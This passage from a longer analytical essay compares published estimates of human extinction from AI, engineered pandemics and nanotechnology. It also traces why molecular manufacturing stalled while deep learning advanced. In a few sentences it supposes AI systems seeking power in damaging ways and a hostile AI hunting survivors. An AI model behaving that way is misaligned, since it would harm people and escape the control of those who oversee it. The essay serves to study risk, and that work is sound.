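| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
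| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% | – |

Respondents to the 2008 survey gave nanotech weapons the same chance as AI of causing human extinction and a much higher chance of causing smaller disasters. The survey also listed nanotechnology accidents as a separate risk. Six years after Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among existential risks, respondents still considered nanotechnology at least as dangerous as AI.

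The audience was broader than the small circle of transhumanists. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) include talks on asteroids, insurance, the 1918 influenza, nuclear terrorism and physics experiments. Two speakers compared modern fears of catastrophe with old religious prophecies about the end of the world. Still, the attendees had chosen to spend four days on the subject, and they did not represent any profession. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but did not state how many people had replied. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a box blank because they thought the risk was zero, which would make the medians too high.

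Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of several biases, including the availability heuristic and unpacking bias. The availability heuristic leads people to think a danger more likely if examples come easily to mind, and the conference had provided many. Unpacking bias leads people to give a larger total when a questionnaire splits one possibility into parts. Nanotechnology had two rows and AI had one, so the layout may have raised nanotechnology's total relative to AI's.

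The rows also overlap, so they can't be added up. "All wars" includes nuclear war and presumably most uses of nanotech weapons, yet the median for extinction by nanotech weapons is higher than the median for extinction by all wars. One person could consistently give both answers only if they expected someone to use the weapons outside a war. More probably, respondents did not check their answers against each other, or different people answered the two questions.

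The last column roughly indicates whether respondents expected anyone to survive. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are equal, as if any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The ratio of the extinction median to the billion-death median is one half for nanotech weapons, one fifth for an engineered pandemic and one hundredth for a natural one. This fits the argument that a hostile AI, unlike a disease, could hunt for survivors.

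These ratios are not true conditional probabilities, because each divides one median by another. To estimate the chance of extinction given a billion deaths, one would divide each person's two answers and then take the median of the results. Suppose three people give 5, 5 and 20 percent for a billion deaths, and 5, 1 and 10 percent for extinction. Both medians are 5 percent, so their ratio is 100 percent, but the individual ratios are 100, 20 and 50 percent, with a median of 50 percent. Blank answers make this worse, because the two medians may come from different groups of people. The difference between AI and natural pandemics is probably too large for these problems to explain, but they could explain the difference between AI and nanotech weapons.

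### From twelve risks to Ord's list

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) still listed nanotechnology as a separate risk, alongside AI, synthetic biology, nuclear war and eight other dangers. Pamlin and Armstrong worried mainly that molecular manufacturing would make large arsenals easy to build, perhaps including nuclear bombs. They mentioned gray goo in a single sentence, as something that "some have conjectured".

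Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" within 100 years, meaning that all human life ends or that civilization collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Their estimate for AI was 0 to 10 percent. Their figure for biological risk was 0.01 percent, according to a comparison by Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results of the 2022 tournament. That is about 200 times lower than the 2008 median for engineered pandemics, even though their definition was wider. They also wrote that an extremely intelligent AI was more likely to cause extinction than any lesser harm, which matches the 100 percent ratio from 2008.

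This match is weak confirmation because Armstrong, like Sandberg and Bostrom, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the project held a workshop there. Pamlin and Armstrong also called their numbers placeholders and said they had tried to assemble existing estimates.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to calculate biological risk with less reliance on opinion. One calculation starts from gain-of-function research on viruses:

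1. An earlier risk assessment put the annual chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent.
2. The same assessment found deliberate misuse about as serious a risk, which doubles the figure.
3. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the United States does a quarter of this research, so they multiplied by four to cover the world.
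4. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization.

The resulting annual risk is between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷. It depends directly on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

Their other calculation extrapolates from past attacks and wars, whose death tolls roughly follow a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, that factor is about three. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then

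(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction. That gives an annual risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Over a century, these results range from about 0.0002 to 0.014 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare them with the 2 percent from the 2008 survey, which is at least 140 times as high. The calculations use past records, so they leave out technology that would let many more people make advanced weapons, which the two researchers considered the main source of future risk. Attacks that killed a handful of people are also poor evidence about one that kills five billion. Survey respondents could take new technology into account, but only by guessing.

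Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. Martin Rees put the odds of a severe setback at 50 percent, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite his figure as the odds of extinction.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are much closer to the 2008 survey than to these calculations. He gave 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 6 for all risks together. He asked readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective and said they were meant to show only the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people could anchor on them too strongly.

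Ord put the risk from his "other" category, which includes nanotechnology, at about 2 percent. His estimate for nanotechnology itself must therefore be lower than that, which is less than half the 2008 median for nanotech weapons alone.

Joe Carlsmith broke his estimate for AI into steps, each a judgment that critics can dispute separately. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results, lists his figures. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that people will be able to build sufficiently advanced systems by 2070, an 80 percent chance that they will then have strong incentives to use them, and a 40 percent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He then gave a 65 percent chance that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion. These multiply to about 14 percent, and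 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent. Hadshar also lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005 percent by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and could then revise them. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and a catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

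The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for long-range questions they rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. This may mean they had better judgment, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters did well mainly by predicting each other, and they were a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

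The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave it a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.38 percent.

Both groups considered AI the likeliest cause of extinction, but they disagreed about which risk ranked second. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction and engineered pathogens only 0.01 percent. Experts judging their own fields gave pathogens of all kinds 1.01 percent and nuclear war 0.55 percent. Ranking pathogens second therefore depends on the biology experts, only seven of whom answered the final survey. Williams warns that they do not represent their field, because the organizers had partly looked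 for people interested in existential risk. The organizers also kept the questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament, for fear of spreading dangerous information, so participants answered them without debate.

For catastrophes, by contrast, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI, giving it a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, against 2.13 percent for AI. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so these figures allow a rough comparison with the 2008 ratios. Dividing the superforecasters' medians for extinction by those for catastrophe gives 18 percent for AI, 2 percent for nuclear war and 1 percent for engineered pathogens. The AI experts' medians give 25 percent for AI. AI still has the highest ratio, but neither group's answers suggest that an AI disaster on this scale would almost certainly kill everyone. Some participants argued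 that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill them.

Superforecasters may have disagreed with experts about AI partly because they doubted that very powerful systems would arrive soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had transformed the economy to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after such systems arrived.

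*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The groups differed in background as well as expertise, as about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually concerned about the subject.

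The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and a person's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts on AI don't show that they are more reliable about extinction. Superforecasters might raise their estimate of extinction risk if they accepted that powerful AI was coming, but their answers to the survey after the tournament suggest a figure nearer 1 percent than 3.

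### AI researchers and the newest estimates

Surveys of AI researchers cover more people but only one danger. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question set no deadline, so even a disaster in 2300 would count. It also covered futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses power.

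*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard gave a very different answer to almost the same question. Even before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. Besides self-selection, the study suggests several other reasons for the difference, including changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI. The 2008 respondents had also chosen to attend an event about catastrophe, so self-selection may have made their figures too high as well.

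In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the question the AI researchers had answered. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher estimates. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published surveys of experts, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk itself.

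The newest expert figures concern catastrophe rather than extinction. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel's median expert expects human-level AI by 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The estimate is 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Even the higher figure is slightly below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two groups contained different people, so the difference does not show that experts became less worried, but it gives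 no sign of a general rise.

The institute also divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for catastrophe from any cause, and then took the median. This calculation is not possible with only the 2008 medians. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

### Comparing the figures

The table puts the main estimates together. A dash means that the source gives no separate figure.

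| Source and year | Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Time horizon | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% weapons, 0.5% accident |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The authors, using existing estimates | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | 0–10% | 0.01% | Listed separately |
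| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | The authors, by calculation | Extinction or permanent collapse | Annual risk, multiplied here by 100 | – | 0.0002–0.014% | – |
| Ord, 2020 | The author | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | Part of "other", about 2% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | – |
| Hadshar and Williams, 2022 tournament | Experts in each field | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 1.01%, including natural pathogens | – |
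| Kauk, on the 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | 5% | – | – |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026 | Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe loss of power | None given | 40–60% | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – |
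| Kauk, 2026 | Language models | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | 10% | – | – |

The AI column cannot be read as a trend because its estimates measure different things. The 2008 and 2023 figures are both 5 percent, but the later one covers more outcomes and has no deadline. Ord's 10 percent is one person's judgment, based on a broad definition.

The wording of a question may affect estimates even more than definitions do. The tournament's researchers also surveyed the public, and the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave different examples. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability, but the survey did not test them.

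Earlier estimates also influence later ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reused the 2008 survey, Pamlin and Armstrong collected earlier figures, and the tournament's organizers gave participants seven previous estimates for AI, four of which were 5 percent. Several similar estimates may therefore be little more informative than one.

Comparisons between dangers in the same survey are more reliable. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, so an estimate partly reflects how worried a person is generally. Taking the ratio of two estimates removes some of this effect. The estimate for AI was 2.5 times the estimate for engineered pandemics in 2008, three times in Ord's list, and about three times the estimate for engineered pathogens among the tournament's experts. Among its superforecasters the ratio was 38, mainly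 because they thought extinction by disease was extremely unlikely.

AI was already ahead of engineered pathogens in 2008, by a margin close to the one that Ord and the tournament's experts gave more than a decade later. The 2008 survey and the tournament have the most similar definitions and deadlines, and the estimate for AI fell from 5 percent in the survey to 3 percent among the tournament's experts and 0.38 percent among its superforecasters. The clearest change is that nanotechnology disappeared from the estimates. It tied for first place in 2008, had a separate entry in 2015, and shared a category in 2020, and the tournament's organizers did not ask about it in 2022. None of these surveys asked the same people about nanotechnology twice, so they can't show whether respondents came to think it less dangerous or researchers just stopped asking.

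## Did progress in deep learning and the stall in molecular manufacturing settle the order?

Between 2012 and 2016, AI programs improved quickly, in ways anyone could measure, while nobody came close to building an assembler. This partly explains why the scientists, entrepreneurs and donors who joined the discussion in those years worried about AI and not nanotechnology. It cannot explain why some people had put AI first long before 2012. The slow progress of molecular manufacturing also did not show that it was impossible.

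### How molecular manufacturing lost its place in US research

In 2003 the U.S. Congress nearly commissioned a study of whether assemblers could work. An early version of its *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* called for a technical evaluation of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. According to the magazine *The New Atlantis*, legislators changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly" very late in the process. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure by themselves, as water molecules do in an ice crystal. Chemists could already make useful materials this way, so there was little need to ask whether it was feasible.

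The NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies working on ordinary nanoscale products, had lobbied for the change. One of its officials told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea of a plot. In a remark reprinted by the Foresight Institute, he said that scientists, and ultimately Congress, had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". In supporting the bill, however, one congressman had looked forward to "an age of self-replication".

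The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried out the study and decided to consider the larger question anyway. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's committee neither endorsed Drexler's calculations nor identified a specific flaw in them. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. A factory that built large objects from molecules would also have to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy. The committee wrote that nobody could reliably predict how close engineers would come to any of these goals, because they had not yet demonstrated many of the basic steps.

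The National Academies committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to recent studies of space elevators. Engineers built space rockets within decades, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed that recommendation.

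Nine years later there was still no focused research program, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on other kinds of nanotechnology. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organizations devoted to Drexler's version, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

### Impossible, unfunded or slow?

From the outside, a technology that cannot work looks much like one that nobody has seriously tried to build, but the two imply different risks. If scientists had proved assemblers impossible, there would be no danger. If money were the only obstacle, a single rich funder could bring the danger back. If assemblers are very hard to build, the danger may be real but distant.

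Nobody proved assemblers impossible. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that they were possible or impossible, and most of the five people it interviewed, who included skeptics, thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive, mainly because it had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, a 2022 forum post, a longtermist with a relevant doctorate guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 20 to 70 percent chance of being feasible. The post defines the term more broadly than Drexler did, to include technologies that rely less on stiff machinery.

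Molecular manufacturing received little funding. The US Department of Energy backed a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that aimed to sharpen a microscope tip by pulling off unwanted atoms one at a time. The 2022 post gives a guess of $10 million to $100 million a year for work fairly well directed toward advanced nanotechnology. Most of that money went to Zyvex, where Freitas had once worked, and to a project at Canadian Bank Note, a security-printing company.

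The work was also very slow. In the early 2000s Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, run many such operations in parallel, and finally assemble a factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 forum post by a computational physicist, nearly all the collaborators worked on theory. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Whenever the microscope tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and the physicist concluded that research on building with diamond was "fairly dead".

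Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and how to reach it. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought the main reason was that the science was hard. Moriarty's experience supports Jones, although one small team cannot show what a large program would have achieved. Jones also estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Difficulty and lack of money reinforced each other. The first steps toward an assembler have few commercial uses, so companies had little reason to fund them, and without those experiments the skeptics had no reason to change their minds.

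### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

The Canadian project has since done on silicon what the Nanofactory Collaboration could not do on diamond. According to a biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, it began as Nanofactory Corporation, which Canadian Bank Note bought in 2017 and which became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers from the project, and the Canadian government has helped fund the work.

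A scanning tunneling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and uses a tiny electric current to detect the atoms below. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, turned this arrangement around. Tall molecules stand on the lower surface, and each acts as a tip that examines a flat silicon chip above it. The same molecules can also serve as tools. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used them to place carbon atoms:

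1. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves a reactive spot.
2. They choose a tool molecule that carries two carbon atoms attached to a germanium atom, and use a voltage to remove the iodine atom that protects the carbon.
3. They turn the voltage off and bring the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter, until the carbon bonds to the reactive spot.
4. They pull the chip away. The bond to the germanium usually breaks first, so the carbon stays on the chip.

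This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team drew an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms, and also joined new pairs to old ones to make chains of four. Building two such chains side by side takes four operations, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. If the operations are independent, about 70 percent of attempts will produce the complete structure of eight carbon atoms.

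The tool's design matters a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same germanium tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom off the chip instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium. This new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

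These experiments bear on Smalley's last objection, that mechanical control could reliably perform only a very short list of reactions. Several reactions now have high success rates, but the list is still short. The researchers placed carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero and made a new image after every tiny step, whereas Drexler's designs call for each device to perform more than a million operations a second. His imagined replicator contained a billion atoms. Even if each operation succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, a sequence of 1,000 would be free of errors only about 37 percent of the time. A factory would therefore need to find and fix its own mistakes. Blue and colleagues managed a first version of this by picking up stray silicon atoms.

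Drexler preferred another route, which starts with biological molecules and gradually moves to harder materials. This field has made much more progress, but mostly toward other goals. In DNA origami, many short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape. *Unraveling the Folding Dynamics of DNA Origami Structures* credits DNA-based materials with the best geometric precision of any soft material, and lists results including a molecular rotor and shells that trap viruses. But it is still difficult to make such structures quickly and with few failures. The structures also assemble themselves in water, without an arm to place each part. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this work with the "little success" of attempts to build the kind of nanomachines Drexler first described.

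Protein design has advanced quickly too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £50 million on *Universal Fabricators*, a program in which 11 teams will try to use proteins to build materials such as optical fibers, membranes and magnets. Its organizers say scientists can now design individual proteins but cannot yet direct trillions of them to form a material large enough to hold.

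The 2022 forum post guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10 percent of the way to molecular manufacturing in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take more than 300 years. The author nevertheless gave a median date of 2110 for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, so they must have expected progress to speed up greatly. They put the chance that it would arrive by 2040 at 4 to 5 percent, or 1 to 2 percent if AI had not transformed the world first.

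Such figures make the danger less urgent without justifying its dismissal. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought dangerous abilities were very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret. A person could therefore think a nanotechnological war would be as deadly as Bostrom feared and still wait for warning signs. 80,000 Hours likewise says the small investment in the technology "reduces the urgency of the issue".

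### What AI programs could do by 2016

AI researchers had the opposite experience. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A neural network is a large set of simple connected units that adjusts the strength of its connections as it sees examples, and deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units. The right category was missing from the Toronto network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for its nearest rival.

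The idea was decades old, and many researchers had considered it a disappointment. The result showed that it worked far better with more than a million labeled pictures and fast graphics chips. This result quickly convinced computer vision specialists, and within a few years nearly all the leading entries used the method. But the program only labeled photographs and had no goals that could conflict with anyone's.

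In 2013 the London company DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games. It received only the picture on the screen and the score, and the researchers used the same design for every game. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. The program was closer to what worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom because it found its own ways to get a reward. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $400 million, and agreed to set up an ethics board. This was a large investment in general learning programs, and nobody had made a comparable one in assemblers.

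Go had long seemed too complex for computers, since players cannot examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from the games of strong human players and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In *Superintelligence*, published less than two years earlier, Bostrom had written that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the recent rate.

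### Who changed their minds

The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom and his colleagues at the institute began to spend more time on the risks of AI in the early 2010s, as a lull in AI research was ending. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but one chapter grew until it replaced the rest and became *Superintelligence*.

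The book reached readers beyond the transhumanist email lists. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, then the new head of the startup investor Y Combinator and later of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a private conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people who worried about superintelligence. Afterward the institute published an open letter that called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed, including Hinton, DeepMind's founders and Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook. Musk gave $10 million for research grants, which Ough describes as the first major funding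 for work on AI safety.

The letter is weak evidence that the signers feared extinction. They endorsed avoiding "potential pitfalls" and agreed that AI systems must do what people want, which someone worried only about faulty self-driving cars could also accept. The letter's main effect was probably to make the subject respectable. In the same year, Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, compared worry about hostile superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

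Hinton's own result in 2012 did not convince him that the danger was near. He publicly changed his mind in May 2023, when programs such as ChatGPT could write fluent text and computer code. He left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

That same month Hinton joined hundreds of other researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not rank the three dangers and did not mention nanotechnology. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, did not sign and called such fears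 premature.

By late 2026, AI systems could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. More than a billion people used AI. In US polls, more people viewed it negatively than positively.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

If deep learning had persuaded people simply by making powerful AI seem closer, AI researchers should have forecast earlier dates for it after 2012. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers and some theorists in 2012 and 2013, and Katja Grace and colleagues ran larger surveys from 2016 on. The table gives the median year by which respondents thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

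| Survey | People who answered | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | About 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The predicted date was later in the second survey than in the first, although ImageNet, the Atari program and AlphaGo all fall in or between the survey years. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, while Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The first survey also included people who had attended conferences on human-level AI. Because of these differences, the later date doesn't mean that researchers became more skeptical. But the figures also don't show that the early successes of deep learning made researchers as a whole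 expect such machines much sooner.

The surveys from 2016 on used nearly the same question, so they are easier to compare. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task was about 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, which fits the arrival of ChatGPT. But respondents did not hold firm views. The 2023 survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, and their median date was 2116.

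### Do the dates fit?

The founders formed their view too early for deep learning to explain it. Yudkowsky had decided by 2004 that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone, and the Singularity Institute was warning about this long before ImageNet. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel on the forum LessWrong, DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with engineered pathogens a close second. Kruel had mentioned nanotechnology in the question, but Legg did not rank it.

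The explanation works better for people outside this group. Yudkowsky set out most of the argument in his 2008 chapter, which attracted little notice outside existing circles. Bostrom's book made a similar case in 2014, and famous entrepreneurs recommended it. Between the two, computers had learned to recognize objects in photographs and Google had bought DeepMind. But in any year, a book by an Oxford philosopher would probably have found more readers than a chapter in an academic collection, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in attention came from deep learning.

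The stall in molecular manufacturing seems to have reduced concern about nanotechnology only slowly. By the time of the Oxford survey in 2008, Smalley had raised his objections, the National Research Council had declined to make a prediction, and nobody had built an assembler. Respondents still gave nanotech weapons the same chance of causing extinction as AI. Nanotechnology dropped out of lists of existential risks later, as the dates by which people had expected it passed.

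Technical progress also does little to explain why AI ranks above engineered pathogens, because biology was advancing quickly too. In 2012, the year of the ImageNet result, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that the bacterial system CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, which soon made genes much easier to edit. The pace of progress was a good reason to worry more about both dangers, but ranking AI first also required an argument about how many people would survive each.

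### Do failed nanotechnology forecasts discredit AI forecasts?

Critics argue that people who wrongly predicted nanotechnology was near deserve less trust when they make forecasts about AI. Joy thought in 2000 that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and Yudkowsky expected them around 2010. They inferred that the danger was near from what physics seemed to allow, and they were wrong about the date. Some of the same people then said similar things about superintelligence.

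This is a fair reason for caution, though the record is not quite as bad as it looks. In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within ten to fifty years, which gives him until 2036. He and Phoenix later told Open Philanthropy that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, but only with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so nobody can say whether they were right. Joy and Yudkowsky attached no such conditions to their dates.

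The usual reply is that progress in AI can be measured. Anyone could check that the best error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen from 26 to 15 percent, or that a program had beaten Lee Sedol at Go. Molecular manufacturing had no comparable measure. Researchers at IBM moved individual atoms with a microscope in 1989, and according to the 2022 forum post, the technique had not improved much since. Early advances in AI were also worth money. A program that recognizes objects in photographs is useful even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, so companies kept paying for better programs.

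Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Bostrom expected AI to win at Go years later than it did, and both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected slower progress than occurred. Yudkowsky's early predictions put AI too soon, so people who worry about AI have erred in both directions. By 2026, people could judge whether machines could do difficult intellectual work from existing systems rather than forecasts.

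Measured progress in deep learning is a much weaker reply to doubts about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. ImageNet scores and Go victories are evidence of what a program can do, but not of what goals a more powerful one would have or whether it could kill everyone. The failed nanotechnology forecasts also don't settle whether assemblers would be dangerous, because no one has built one.

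## Did reasoning about neglected problems move money from biosecurity to AI safety?

Reasoning about neglected problems mostly did not move money from biosecurity to AI safety. In the late 2010s effective altruists gave about $40 million a year to each. By 2024 the movement's largest funder was giving AI safety more than five times as much as biosecurity, but mainly because its AI grants had grown. It has since greatly increased both. Neglectedness helped persuade donors to consider AI safety, but they ranked it first mostly because they believed AI might arrive soon and could do more lasting damage than a pathogen.

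### Three factors

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns these criteria into a formula:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
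- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar.

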